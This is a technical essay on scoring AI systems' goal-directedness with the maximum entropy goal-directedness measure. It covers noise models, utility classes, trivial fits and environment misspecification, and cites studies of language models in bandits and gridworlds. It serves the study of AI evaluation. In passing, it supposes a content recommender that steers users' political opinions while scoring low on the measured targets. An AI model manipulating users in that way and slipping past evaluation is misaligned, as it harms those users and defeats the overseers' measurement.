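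β also goes to infinity for any optimal policy. A mouse that always takes the better of two steps and a chess program that always finds the single best of 30 moves both have infinite β, although their scores are 0.69 and 3.40 nats. If every outcome has the same utility, all values of β predict the same random behaviour and the data can't distinguish them. Helzner needs a prior partly for this reason, since without one a record of nothing but best choices has no finite best-fitting β.

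A ceiling on β can make its estimates unreliable. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) describes language models playing bandit games, in which a player repeatedly chooses among options and has to learn their payoffs. The researchers fitted a learning rate and a β to each run. When the options paid equally, the typical β for every group was between 4.9984 and 4.9991, effectively at its ceiling. The learning rate estimates were highly reliable, but the reliability of β was about zero, as one would expect when its values barely vary.

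A low β is also hard to interpret. Helzner lists several rival explanations: the system may be maximising something else, its randomness may not have the Boltzmann form, or its preferences may change during the session. MEG is ambiguous in the same way, because a low score can mean either that the system pursues the goal weakly or that the evaluator tested the wrong goal. But MEG also measures how well the best β predicts the system's behaviour, which can't be read from the value of β alone.

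### Cheap mistakes and costly ones

Fitting β determines how much noise the model contains, but not how that noise is distributed across errors. In a Boltzmann model, errors become less likely as they lose more utility, whereas in an epsilon-greedy model the probability of an error doesn't depend on how much utility it loses.

Suppose two systems repeatedly choose among three actions worth 1, 0 and −10. Both take the best action 90% of the time, but the first divides its mistakes evenly between the other two actions, while the second never takes the action worth −10.

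| | First system | Second system |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of the actions worth 1, 0, −10 | 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.90, 0.10, 0 |
| Expected utility | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Best-fitting β | 0.32 | 2.20 |
| Score with Boltzmann noise, in nats | 0.34 | 0.77 |
| Score with epsilon-greedy noise, in nats | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The epsilon-greedy model gives both systems the same score because that score depends only on how often they take the best action. The Boltzmann model gives the first system less than half the score of the second. At β = 2.20, which suits the second system, the disastrous action has a probability of about 3 in 100 billion. The first system takes it one time in twenty, and those choices alone would add 1.21 nats to a forecaster's average loss per choice, more than the total of 1.10 nats for uniform guessing. The first system therefore needs a lower β, 0.32. At that value the model assigns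 the three actions probabilities of 57%, 41% and 2%, which greatly understates how often the system takes the best action.

The score depends on how bad the worst action is, even if the behaviour stays the same. If the worst action were worth −100, the first system's score would drop to 0.25. Changing the unit or zero point doesn't affect MEG, but making the worst action worse changes the relative value of the outcomes.

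The first system's low score is reasonable if its mistakes come from its choices, because a system that accepts a loss of 10 one time in twenty shows little sign of caring about that loss. But suppose a robot aims for the best action every time, and a loose wire throws it off at random 15% of the time, so that it lands on each action equally often on those occasions. It would behave exactly like the first system. The epsilon-greedy model describes this robot correctly, but using the Boltzmann model would lead us to misread the loose wire's effects as indifference to the loss.

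A mixture model can represent both systems by assuming that each makes a Boltzmann choice most of the time and a completely random one at some fitted rate. It fits the first system perfectly with infinite β and a 15% rate of random choices, which gives a score of 0.70. The second system's score stays at 0.77. However, the mixture is no longer justified by the maximum entropy argument, which assumes that the observer knows only the agent's expected utility. Its extra parameter also makes it easier to fit chance patterns in a short record.

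### Random moves near a cliff

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG on epsilon-greedy policies in CliffWorld, a windy grid with a cliff along the top row and a goal in the top right corner. They scored nine policies, with epsilon from 0.1 to 0.9, in two ways. The known-utility score uses the environment's own reward. The unknown-utility score is the highest they found among utility functions of the agent's position, represented by a neural network with one hidden layer of 256 units. The result of that search depends on the network's random starting weights, so they averaged several runs.

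| Epsilon | Known-utility score | Unknown-utility score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 17.4 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 6.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 0.6 | 0.04 | 1.0 |
| 0.7 | 0.003 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | 0.001 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.091 |

Both scores fall towards zero as the policies become more random, which MacDermott and colleagues expected, but the known-utility scores start surprisingly low. In their companion experiment with goals of different widths, an optimal policy for a single goal square scored 37.8 on the known utility and 34.3 on the unknown one. With an epsilon of 0.1, the known-utility score is 94% lower than in that experiment, while the unknown-utility score is only 24% lower.

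Random falls off the cliff, which are penalised, could explain the gap, although this is an inference that MacDermott and colleagues do not discuss. The goal square lies next to the cliff, so even an agent that has reached the goal will sometimes step off the edge at random. A Boltzmann agent that valued the reward enough to head reliably for the goal would almost never fall. The fitted β therefore has to be low, as it was for the first system in the three-action example, and the model then gives all the agent's sensible moves too low a probability.

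When the utility function is free to vary, the search can choose one that penalizes the cliff less. In the three-action example, a utility function that rated the two inferior actions equally would raise the first system's score from 0.34 to 0.70. A rough calculation suggests that something similar happens in CliffWorld. If one of four moves is best, an agent with epsilon 0.1 makes that move 92.5% of the time, including the times it picks it at random. A model whose noise matched the agent's errors would then keep about 75% of an optimal policy's score, and the unknown-utility score keeps 76%. The agreement is partly luck, because some squares have more than one best move and the agent's errors take it to squares an optimal agent would rarely visit. Rescoring the same policies with a milder penalty for the cliff could test the explanation.

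The agent made the best available move at least nine times in ten, but someone who saw only the score of 2.4 might conclude that it was barely pursuing the goal.

### Mistakes that repeat

The Boltzmann and epsilon-greedy models both assume that, given the current state, an agent's errors don't depend on its past actions. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, argue that this assumption is wrong for people. They describe a commuter with three routes to work who takes the second-best one four days in a row. Anyone watching would expect the same route on the fifth day, but a Boltzmann model with a known reward still predicts the best one.

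Refitting β helps only a little. If the routes are worth 1, 0.9 and 0, and the commuter always takes the one worth 0.9, no value of β gives that route a probability above 42%. The commuter is completely predictable but scores only 0.23 nats out of a possible 1.10.

Laidlaw and Dragan tested several models on recordings of people playing *Overcooked*, a video game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. In all three kitchen layouts, the Boltzmann model predicted the players' next actions no better than random guessing did. The players were obviously trying to deliver soup, yet a goal-directedness score based on those predictions would have been about zero. Fitting β more carefully might have raised the score somewhat.

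Laidlaw and Dragan's alternative applies the Boltzmann rule to whole policies. A policy's prior probability is proportional to the exponential of β times its expected reward, and each observed action updates the probabilities of all the policies. A player who has gone round the counter the long way twice probably follows a policy that includes the long way, so the model assigns that route a higher probability. This model predicted people nearly as well as one trained on many recordings of human play, although it learned only from the current game, which lasted less than three minutes. Laidlaw and Dragan did not use it to measure agency. A score based on it would reflect consistent habits as well as pursuit of the goal, and the measurer would have to separate the two.

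A simpler fix is to let β vary from state to state, as Lerner (2024) proposes for models of human behaviour in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*. With a separate β for each side, the model exactly fits the lopsided mouse, which always finds the cheese on the left but only 60% of the time on the right, and the mouse's score rises from 0.19 to 0.36. But this change also raises the score of a mouse that always steps left, wherever the cheese is. An infinite β when the cheese is on the left and a negative infinite one when it is on the right would predict every step, so this mouse would get the maximum score for wanting the cheese even though it ignores it. Even if β cannot be negative, it scores 0.35, almost as much as the lopsided mouse. A good fit is therefore weaker evidence about the goal when the noise model is more flexible.

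The ordinary model sometimes works even when people's errors are systematic. Ghosal and colleagues simulated people with three biases: shortsightedness, attention only to the most intense moments, and optimism about chance events. Fitting β made the inferred rewards more accurate for the first two, though often less accurate than those of a learner that knew the bias. It did not help with optimism, and for some strong forms of that bias, no combination of reward function and β came close to the simulated behaviour.

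They also ran a small study in which seven people steered through a gridworld with slippery controls and compared pairs of routes. The fitted β worked better than β = 1 for the steering and no worse for the comparisons, which people made almost perfectly. A person's β evidently depends on how hard it is to carry out a choice, so a value measured in one task may not apply to another.

### Noise in language models' choices

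Language models could err differently from people, and researchers have begun to test this. *Decision Aggregation under Quantal Response* (2026) tested a language model on 400 scenarios in which it saw a coloured ball and had to infer which of two boxes the ball came from. The researchers fitted a logistic curve, the two-option form of the Boltzmann rule, to how often the model chose a box given the probability that the ball came from it. The curve became flatter as they raised the model's sampling temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it picks words. This agrees with the Boltzmann rule, but the curve would also be flatter if the model sometimes guessed at random.

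The bandit experiments suggest that models repeat their errors. The models learned slowly and chose almost deterministically, so early luck could fix a preference that later evidence hardly changed. Such a model makes few random slips, and its mistakes look more like habit than Boltzmann noise.

The most detailed test so far is *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026). The researchers had three language models, Gemma 4, Muse Glimmer and Qwen 3.8, play three games in which a player's own earnings can conflict with a partner's or with an environmental benefit. In each round the model chose a number from 0 to 10, such as how many tokens to contribute to a common pot. The researchers told it what to care about. Each game had 500 scenarios, and they repeated 100 of them ten times to see how much the choices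 varied.

Their model of behaviour starts with the Boltzmann rule and adds four departures: completely random lapses, a tendency to repeat or avoid the previous choice, a tendency to look only one round ahead, and discounting of later rounds. They estimate these together with the preferences, using priors that favour near-optimal play. They also fix the overall scale of the utility weights, because otherwise a change in scale could be offset by a change in β.

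On scenarios held out from the fitting, Abels and colleagues' full model predicted choices better than an optimal planner with the instructed preferences and a fitted β, in every game and on all six measures. This comparison changes both the noise and the preferences, since the full model estimates preferences instead of taking them from the instructions. The full model also predicted choices better than a version with the instructed preferences and all the noise parameters fitted, which shows that part of its advantage came from the preferences. A planner with fitted preferences and almost no noise did worse than the full model as well, so some allowance for error is necessary. Abels and colleagues do not report a comparison of fitted preferences with Boltzmann errors alone against fitted preferences with all the departures, which would isolate the shape of the noise.

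## Which utility functions are allowed

A measurer often has no particular goal in mind. MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a content recommender that someone suspects of trying to change its users' preferences, without knowing in what way. For such cases they define an unknown-utility score. The measurer chooses a utility class 𝒰, a set of candidate utility functions, and takes the highest known-utility score that any member of it achieves:

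$$\mathrm{MEG}_{\mathcal{U}}(\pi) = \max_{U \in \mathcal{U}} \mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi).$$

One way to choose the class is to name some *target variables*, features of the world that the system might care about, and allow every utility function of those variables. If the only target variable is whether the mouse gets the cheese, the mouse can prefer cheese, prefer no cheese, or be indifferent. Any other utility function differs from one of these only in its scale and zero point. The score is the same for wanting cheese and for wanting to avoid it, so here the unknown-utility score equals the known-utility score for cheese.

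Other target variables can give the same mouse a very different score. This table shows scores in nats for five mice in the three-square grid, where the cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right.

| Mouse | Target: cheese or no cheese | Target: final square | Target: final square and side of the cheese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always steps towards the cheese | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Always steps left | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
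| Steps towards the cheese 80% of the time | 0.19 | 0 | 0.19 |
| Always finds it on the left, 60% of the time on the right | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.36 |
| Flips a coin | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The mouse that always gets the cheese scores zero when the target variable is its final square, because it ends up on each side half the time. MacDermott and colleagues make a similar point about systems that take instructions. A robot that goes to whichever room its owner names may visit all the rooms equally often, so it seems to have no preference among them unless the measurer includes the instruction in the target variables.

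### Searching for the best utility function

A large class of utility functions has too many members to score one by one. MacDermott and colleagues therefore give the utility function adjustable parameters θ, such as the weights of a neural network, and extend their algorithm for known utility functions to adjust θ along with the rationality parameter β. Each round runs soft value iteration for the current utility function and β, compares the resulting model policy with the system's policy, and changes β and θ to predict the system better.

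The update for β is the same as before. The update for θ is easiest to follow when the utility function is a table with one number per square, which the system collects whenever it is on that square. The slope of the average log-probability with respect to a square's number is

$$\beta \times (\text{system's expected visits} - \text{model's expected visits}).$$

When β is positive, the algorithm therefore raises the utility of squares that the system visits more often than the model predicts and lowers the utility of squares it visits less often. MacDermott and colleagues leave β out of their update, which changes only the step size as long as β is positive.

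If the class of utility functions contains every rescaled version of its members, β is redundant, because doubling all the utilities has the same effect as doubling β. The search then amounts to inverse reinforcement learning with the maximum causal entropy model. The score is how much better than chance the inferred utility function predicts the system's behavior.

With a table of utilities and β fixed at 1, the average log-probability is concave in the table's entries, so any local maximum the search finds is also a global maximum. A table is impractical for a large environment, though, and a neural network has no such guarantee. The search can then stop at a utility function that is better than all its neighbours but worse than a distant one. Every utility function the search tries belongs to the class, so its score cannot exceed the class's maximum, and the algorithm therefore gives a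 lower bound on the unknown-utility score. If the measurer estimates soft values and expected utilities by sampling, the bound is only approximate.

### A utility function that fits anything

Suppose a mouse moves left or right ten times, following a card that lists the results of ten coin flips, and a utility function gives 0 for each move that matches the card and −1 for each move that does not. The mouse is following the only optimal policy, so it gets the maximum score of 10 ln 2, or 6.93 nats, for a goal that consists only of doing what it did.

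The same construction works for any policy in any MDP. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) proves that a policy is optimal if the reward is 0 for every action it might take and −1 for every other action. If the policy is deterministic, it is the only optimal one. A utility class that includes all functions of the system's own actions therefore gives every deterministic system the maximum score.

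The Boltzmann model can also fit a stochastic policy exactly, if β = 1 and the utility of each action is the logarithm of the probability that the system takes it. The score is then the loss from uniform guessing minus the entropy of the system's own behaviour. It measures how far the behaviour is from uniformly random, whether or not the behaviour achieves anything. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that scoring a language model for goals about the text it outputs would not be very insightful.

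### Ruling out the trivial fit

MacDermott and colleagues avoid the trivial fit by leaving the system's actions out of the target variables. Suppose a mouse enters a house by the north door or the south door with equal probability, and can then go to the kitchen or the cellar. It always goes to the kitchen from the north door and to the cellar from the south door. A utility function that depends only on the final room cannot explain both choices, because whichever room has the higher utility, the mouse goes to the other one half the time. The best-fitting model is indifference between the rooms, which scores zero.

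*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) states that, for some sets of policies, no reward over states makes exactly those policies optimal. At each state, the available actions offer different lotteries over the next state, so a set of policies implies preferences among those lotteries. If some reward over states makes exactly those policies optimal, the preferences must be coherent, but some sets of policies imply incoherent preferences.

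Leaving out the actions doesn't help if the states record them. In the last column of the table of mice, the target variables are the final square and the side of the cheese. The final square shows which way the mouse stepped, so the trivial fit is possible again and every deterministic mouse scores 0.69. Including a log file or a video of the system would cause the same problem. Leaving out the actions can also underrate a system that cares about its own conduct. For example, someone who keeps promises whatever the consequences might score poorly on every utility function of the consequences.

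An evaluator can also restrict the class directly, for instance to utility functions that are zero in almost every state. But the system's goal may lie outside the class. If the class includes only utility functions over clicks and purchases, a recommender that steers its users' political opinions may get a low score even if it does so very effectively. MacDermott and colleagues warn that the score can be misleadingly low when a system pursues a variable that nobody thought to measure.

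The remaining option, which MacDermott and colleagues mention but do not develop, is to allow complex utility functions but penalise them. Suppose the measurer subtracts the utility function's description length, in nats, from the score. Writing down ten coin flips takes ten bits, or 6.93 nats, which cancels the gain from the card. A desire for cheese has to be described only once for all trials. If that takes 20 bits, a mouse that always steps towards the cheese makes up for the penalty after 20 trials, and every later trial adds to its score.

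However, the penalty depends on the language used to describe the goal, because a goal that takes one word in one language may take a page in another. It also lowers the scores of systems whose goals are complicated. For example, a system that promoted human well-being would need a long record of behaviour before its score turned positive.

### Scores from different classes

Adding utility functions to a class cannot lower the score, because the maximum still includes all the old functions. In the table of mice, no score in the last column is lower than the scores to its left. The lopsided mouse's score rises from 0.19 to 0.36 when the measurer adds the final square and the side of the cheese to the target variables, although its behaviour is the same.

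Scores of 0.36 from one class and 0.19 from another therefore do not show that the first system is more goal-directed. Systems need to be compared using the same class, and even then the score is informative only if that class fits some behaviours badly. The three-square grid has four deterministic policies: towards the cheese, away from it, always left and always right. With cheese as the target, two score 0.69 and two score zero. With the final square and the side of the cheese as targets, all four score 0.69, so a high score means only that the mouse is predictable.

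A larger class of utility functions also fits more of the chance patterns in a short record. With cheese as the target, the coin-flipping mouse's estimated score over ten recorded trials averages about 0.05 nats per trial. If the targets are the final square and the side the cheese is on, and the cheese is on each side five times, the average is about 0.12 nats per trial. A score estimated from recordings can therefore exceed the true maximum for the class, even though the search tends to fall short of that maximum.

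### Wider goals in CliffWorld

In CliffWorld, the known-utility score of an optimal policy tended to fall as the goal region widened. MacDermott and colleagues also calculated unknown-utility scores for the same policies by searching among utility functions that depend only on the agent's position and averaging several runs.

| Goal squares | Known-utility score | Unknown-utility score |
|---|---|---|
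| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 ± 2.6 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 ± 0.5 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 ± 0.5 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 ± 0.6 |

Unlike the known-utility score, the unknown-utility score hardly changes with the width of the goal. MacDermott and colleagues attribute this to the optimal policy consistently heading for the nearest part of the goal region, even when there are four goal squares. The policy would do just as well on a utility function that rewarded only that part. Fewer policies do well on this narrower utility function, so doing well on it is stronger evidence of a goal.

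A single choice among four doors shows the same effect. Suppose two of the doors have food behind them and a mouse always takes the nearer one. Two of the four actions are optimal for getting food, so the mouse scores ln(4/2), or 0.69 nats, for wanting food. It scores ln 4, or 1.39 nats, for wanting to go through that particular door. Anyone searching for the best-fitting utility function would therefore choose the one that rewards going through that door, even if the mouse cares only about food.

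The known-utility score rises slightly at four squares. Random variation did not cause this, because the calculation uses no random starting weights. The extra goal square may have broken a tie between routes. The score of an optimal policy depends on how many ways of acting are equally good, so widening the goal can raise the score by breaking ties or lower it by creating them. The fitting may also have stopped too early, since the best β for an optimal policy is infinite.

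The other oddity is that the unknown-utility score for one square, 34.3, is below the known-utility score of 37.8. This could not happen if the search had found the true maximum. The environment's reward depends only on the agent's position, and a network with 256 hidden units can represent any assignment of values to 40 squares. The class therefore contains the environment's reward, or something very close to it, so the maximum score over the class must be at least about 37.8. The average run fell short of that maximum by 3.5 nats or more.

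That shortfall is larger than the spread of the unknown-utility scores, which range from 32.1 to 35.4, so the differences between goal widths probably mean little. Every run gives a lower bound, so reporting the best run would have given a tighter bound than reporting the average. If the measurer already knows a plausible utility function, the search could also start from it.

### Means that look like ends

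An agent that wants some distant outcome usually has to bring about other things first. MacDermott and colleagues prove a theorem about when these intermediate steps look like goals in their own right. Let *D* be the system's decisions, *T* the distant outcome and *S* a set of intermediate variables. Suppose that *S* screens off the decisions from the outcome, meaning that for anyone who knows *S*, learning the decisions as well would reveal nothing more about *T*. Then

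$$\mathrm{MEG}_T(D) \le \mathrm{MEG}_S(D).$$

The system looks at least as directed at the intermediate variables as at the outcome. MacDermott and colleagues call these *pseudo-terminal goals*, because the system's behaviour is indistinguishable from pursuing them as ends in themselves.

The proof converts any utility function of the outcome into one of the intermediate variables. Each value of *S* gets the average utility of the outcomes that follow from it:

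$$U^S(s) = \sum_t P(T = t \mid S = s)\, U^T(t).$$

Because *S* screens off the decisions from *T*, these probabilities are the same whatever policy the system follows. Every policy therefore has the same expected utility under the new function as under the old one, and the most random policy at each level of expected utility is also the same. So for any utility function over *T*, some utility function over *S* predicts the system's decisions equally well, and another may predict them better.

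For example, suppose a mouse that gets the cheese has a 90% chance of being full that evening, and one that misses it has a 20% chance. If being full is worth 1 and being hungry 0, the converted utility function gives 0.9 for cheese and 0.2 for no cheese. A mouse that gets the cheese 80% of the time has an expected utility of 0.76 and scores 0.19 nats under either function.

The theorem can fail without the screening-off condition. The mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69 for cheese but zero for its final square, even though reaching that square is a step towards the cheese. The square does not screen off the decision from getting the cheese, because the side the cheese is on affects both which way the mouse steps and whether that step succeeds. The mouse wants to be on the left in some trials and on the right in others. Once the measurer adds the side of the cheese to the intermediate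 variables, the score rises to 0.69, as the theorem requires.

MacDermott and colleagues conclude that if an agent pursues a goal about next week, its behaviour will also show a goal about tomorrow, so a measurer need not look arbitrarily far ahead for evidence. But the description of tomorrow has to include everything through which today's decisions affect next week. A description that complete may well record the system's actions, and then any predictable system would get a high score. The theorem is most useful when decisions affect the later outcome through only a few variables, as when the mouse's decisions affect its hunger only through the cheese.

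Changing the environment can help show whether an agent wants something as a means or as an end. Arghal and colleagues put GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, in grids where a locked door blocked the way to the goal. The model picked up the key in all 100 runs, which it would do whether it wanted the key for its own sake or only to open the door. When the researchers removed the door, the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and three-quarters of its non-optimal moves in the grids without a door were towards the key. So the model mostly treated the key as a means, but was still somewhat drawn to it when it had no use.

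### This cheese, any cheese, or an end to hunger

Rajcic and Søgaard object that a goal can be described at many levels of detail. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that particular piece, any cheese at all, or an end to its hunger. It might or might not chase a replacement piece, or go for cheese it could only eat later. A tennis player may want to win the match, or to win by a certain margin. One can always add another condition to the description of a goal, and they argue that it is very hard to tell whether a system is directed at the goal with or without that condition.

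The score alone cannot determine how detailed the target should be, because a more detailed target never scores lower than a less detailed one. Any utility function of "cheese or no cheese" is also a utility function of "which piece of cheese, if any". Suppose the grid has cheddar on one side and brie on the other, and the mouse always goes for the cheddar. It scores zero for wanting any cheese, since it would get some either way, and 0.69 for wanting a particular kind. If there is only one piece of cheese, the two descriptions get the same score, so the measurer has to prefer the simpler one on other grounds or test the mouse in a grid with two kinds.

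MacDermott and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They acknowledge that the score depends heavily on the choice of variables, including whether a variable has two possible values or many. They answer that the score measures the evidence that a chosen set of variables provides about a system's goal-directedness. On this view, the cheddar-loving mouse can score zero with one set and 0.69 with another without contradiction.

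Rajcic and Søgaard conclude, more sceptically, that goal-directedness is not an objective property and that a score shows only how well a formal model fits a system. They are right that nothing in the mouse's behaviour determines which variables to use, but that does not make the score a matter of opinion. Two people who agree on the target variables and on how the grid works must get the same score for the mouse, and either of them could still have predicted it wrongly.

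## How the model of the environment changes the result

Two people who agree on the target variables can still score the same mouse differently if they disagree about its surroundings. A measurer has to list the actions the mouse could have taken, say what each would have led to, and decide how much later rewards count. The measurer also chooses which situations to include and assumes something about what the mouse believes. Recordings of behaviour don't supply all of this. MacDermott and colleagues point out that their algorithms need to run other policies in the environment, because the score compares what the system achieves with what those policies would have achieved.

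### Counting the actions

The mouse that steps towards the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19 nats when the measurer lists two actions, "towards" and "away". Suppose the measurer splits "away" into two actions, stepping away left foot first and stepping away right foot first, which the mouse uses equally often. The mouse's behaviour has not changed, but uniform guessing now has a log loss of ln 3, or 1.10 nats. The best-fitting Boltzmann model gives the three actions probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, which have an entropy of 0.64 nats, so the score rises to 0.46.

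| Actions listed | Mouse that finds the cheese 80% of the time | Coin-flipping mouse |
|---|---|---|
| One "towards", one "away" | 0.19 | 0 |
| One "towards", two "away" | 0.46 | 0.06 |
| Two "towards", one "away" | 0.04 | 0.06 |

The cause is the uniform baseline, which gives every label the same probability. With two labels for stepping away, random choice finds the cheese only a third of the time, so even the coin-flipper, which finds it half the time, seems to be seeking it. With two labels for stepping towards the cheese, random choice finds it two-thirds of the time. The coin-flipper is then further below the baseline than the 80% mouse is above it, so the coin-flipper gets the higher score. Adding labels can inflate a score without limit. With ten labels for "away", the 80% mouse scores 1.44.

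The Boltzmann rule has the same weakness when it is used to model people, as the red and blue buses showed. *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) tested a correction for it. Online participants chose a path across a grid with an obstacle in the middle. When there was one good path on each side, 47.5% went left. Other participants saw two more good paths on the right, similar to the one already there. The Boltzmann rule predicted that 23% of them would go left, but 41% did.

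Their model divides each option's Boltzmann weight by its total similarity to all the options, itself included. Options that are identical in every relevant feature count as one and share its probability equally. Options that are similar but not identical count as more than one option but fewer than their full number. For the path experiment, the model predicted that 47.5% would still go left, which is closer to 41% than the Boltzmann prediction is. However, the second group had only 37 people, so the experiment could not rule out a modest effect of the extra paths.

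Bobu and colleagues wanted to predict human behaviour rather than score agency, but the same correction would also fix the score if the measurer applied it to both the baseline and the model. The baseline would then give "towards" a probability of one half and each way of stepping away a quarter. The 80% mouse would again score 0.19 and the coin-flipper zero. Correcting only the model would leave the 80% mouse at 0.46, because refitting β already gives the model the right probabilities in this case.

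The measurer still has to decide which actions count as duplicates. Actions should count as duplicates when they do the same thing, not when they have similar values. If all the inferior moves in a chess position counted as one because they all lose, a program that always found the single best of 30 moves would score 0.69 nats instead of 3.40. The measurer also has to choose how finely to distinguish what actions do.

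### Errors in the dynamics and the discount factor

A measurer may have the right list of actions but be slightly wrong about what they lead to, or about how steeply the system discounts later rewards. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) studies how such errors affect IRL. It proves that a learner who assumes Boltzmann rationality with the wrong β still ranks all policies correctly, given unlimited data from a Boltzmann-rational agent, because the wrong β only rescales the inferred rewards. With the wrong discount factor or transition probabilities, the learner can infer a reward function whose optimal policies differ from those of the true one. Skalse and Abate supposed that small errors would at least lead to similar policies.

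Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, showed that an arbitrarily small error in the discount factor or the dynamics can leave the inferred reward function about as far from the true one as an unrelated reward function would be. They measured the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0, when both rank policies the same way, to 1, when they rank them in the opposite order. Unrelated reward functions are about 0.5 apart on this scale.

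A mouse, for example, can go to its nest directly or through a tunnel. We can change any reward function by adding 900 to the reward for entering the tunnel and subtracting 1,000 from the reward for leaving it one step later. With a discount factor of 0.9, these changes cancel because 0.9 × 1,000 = 900, so a measurer who assumes 0.9 cannot tell from the mouse's behaviour whether they belong in the reward function. If the true factor is 0.91, they lower the value of entering the tunnel by 10, which may be enough to reverse the mouse's preference. The same problem arises if the floor is slippery and the measurer is wrong about how often the mouse slips. Adding 100 to the reward for a successful step and subtracting 900 from the reward for a slip leaves the expected reward unchanged if steps succeed 90% of the time, but lowers it by 10 if they succeed 89% of the time.

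These are worst cases. Few real goals involve huge rewards that almost cancel, and Skalse and Abate note that a narrower set of candidate reward functions might exclude such pairs. For example, if only one transition carries any reward, the discount factor does not affect which policies are optimal. But it is difficult to narrow the set without losing the true reward function.

Measuring goal-directedness requires less than IRL does, because the inferred goal only has to predict behaviour well and need not be correct. If the utility class allows any reward for any transition, some utility function trivially fits the system's own actions under whatever dynamics the measurer assumes. An error in the dynamics then makes the inferred goal wrong but leaves the unknown-utility score on recorded behaviour unchanged. This robustness is of little use, however, because a score from such a class is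 uninformative anyway.

For a known utility function, an error in the environment model matters most when two options are nearly equal in value. Suppose a mouse always chooses a whole cheese, worth 3, over a crumb, worth 1. On half its trials both are available immediately, and on the other half the cheese arrives three steps later than the crumb. With a discount factor of 0.70, the delayed cheese is worth 3 × 0.70³ = 1.03, so the mouse always makes the better choice and scores 0.69 per trial. With a factor of 0.69, the delayed cheese is worth 0.99, so waiting for it counts as a mistake and the score drops to 0.33. Changing the factor from 0.90 to 0.80 would not change the score, because the delayed cheese is clearly worth more than the crumb at both values.

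Refitting β makes the score very sensitive to near-ties. If a system always takes the better of two options, an arbitrarily large β will predict its choices perfectly, even if the options differ in value by only a thousandth and that difference comes from an error in the measurer's model of the environment. The measurer could recompute the score over a plausible range of dynamics and discount factors, and distrust it if it changes sharply.

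### What the system believes

A system can pursue a goal competently even when its model of the environment is wrong. Suppose a lamp lights up on the side where the cheese is, and a mouse learns to run to the lamp. Someone then rewires the lamp so that it lights up on the cheese's side only half the time. The mouse still runs to the lamp on every trial, but it gets the cheese no more often than it would by choosing a side at random, so it scores zero for pursuing cheese. If the measurer instead calculates expected utility using the mouse's belief that the cheese is by the lamp, the mouse scores 0.69.

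Allowing false beliefs makes the score easy to inflate. A mouse that always steps left would also score 0.69 for wanting cheese if the measurer assumed it believed the cheese was always on the left. Dennett's example of a lectern that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world attributes a belief in the same way. To avoid this, the measurer needs an independent reason to attribute the belief, such as the mouse's history with the lamp.

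Competence limits how false a map can be. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, considered agents that can follow instructions made up of a series of sub-goals. They proved that if an agent achieves all such goals up to some length at a reasonable rate, its policy contains an approximate model of the environment's transition probabilities. Their method offers the agent a choice between two incompatible goals and notes which one it goes for, since a competent agent tends to choose the one it is more likely to achieve. If *n* is the greatest number of sub-goals and the agent succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent, the error in estimating a transition probability *P* is at most

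$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For an agent that handles up to 51 sub-goals and succeeds at least half as often as an optimal agent would, this error bound is 0.14 when *P* is 0.5. We can't recover anything about the transition probabilities from an agent that is optimal only for goals about the next step. The result also doesn't apply to the lamp-following mouse, because it is not competent at getting cheese in the rewired grid.

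### Predicting the same agent somewhere new

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, asked how far an observer can predict an agent in an environment where nobody has seen it act. They made prediction easier by assuming that the agent chooses whatever maximises expected utility according to an internal causal model, and that the observer sees its decisions, their circumstances and the resulting utility, which lies between 0 and 1. They also assumed that the agent is *grounded*, meaning its model gives the correct probabilities for the effects of every decision in the original environment.

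The new environment fixes some variable *Z* at a value *z*. The observer tries to rule out at least one decision. In the original environment, let *P*_d(*z*) be the probability that *Z* takes this value when the agent makes decision *d*, and let E_d[*Y* | *z*] be the average utility when it does. If the agent has no further information to act on, the main theorem states that the observer can rule out a decision *d\** exactly when some other decision *d* satisfies

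$$P_d(z)\,\mathbb{E}_d[Y \mid z] \;>\; P_{d^*}(z)\,\mathbb{E}_{d^*}[Y \mid z] + 1 - P_{d^*}(z).$$

The left side is the value of *d* if it fails in every case where *Z* was originally different, and the right side is the value of *d\** if it succeeds in all of them. If no pair of decisions passes this test, the agent could hold different models that fit all the data but lead to different decisions.

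Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1. Doctors plan to use it for patients who also take a drug that holds their blood pressure at a particular level. In the original data, 40% of patients were at that level. Treatment 1 worked for all of them and treatment 0 for half. Nobody knows how the other 60% would have responded at that level, so the AI may believe that treatment 1 would succeed for 40% to 100% of patients, and treatment 0 for 20% to 80%. The ranges overlap, so the observer can't rule out either treatment. One model that fits the data gives success rates of 80% for treatment 1 and 20% for treatment 0, while another gives 40% and 80%.

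In the original environment, treatment 1 succeeds for 60% of patients and treatment 0 for 40%. Once the AI has finished exploring, it always chooses treatment 1, so it gets the maximum score of 0.69 for wanting its patients to recover. Its goal is clear, but an observer who knows that goal, and knows that the AI is optimal, still can't predict what it will do for patients on the drug.

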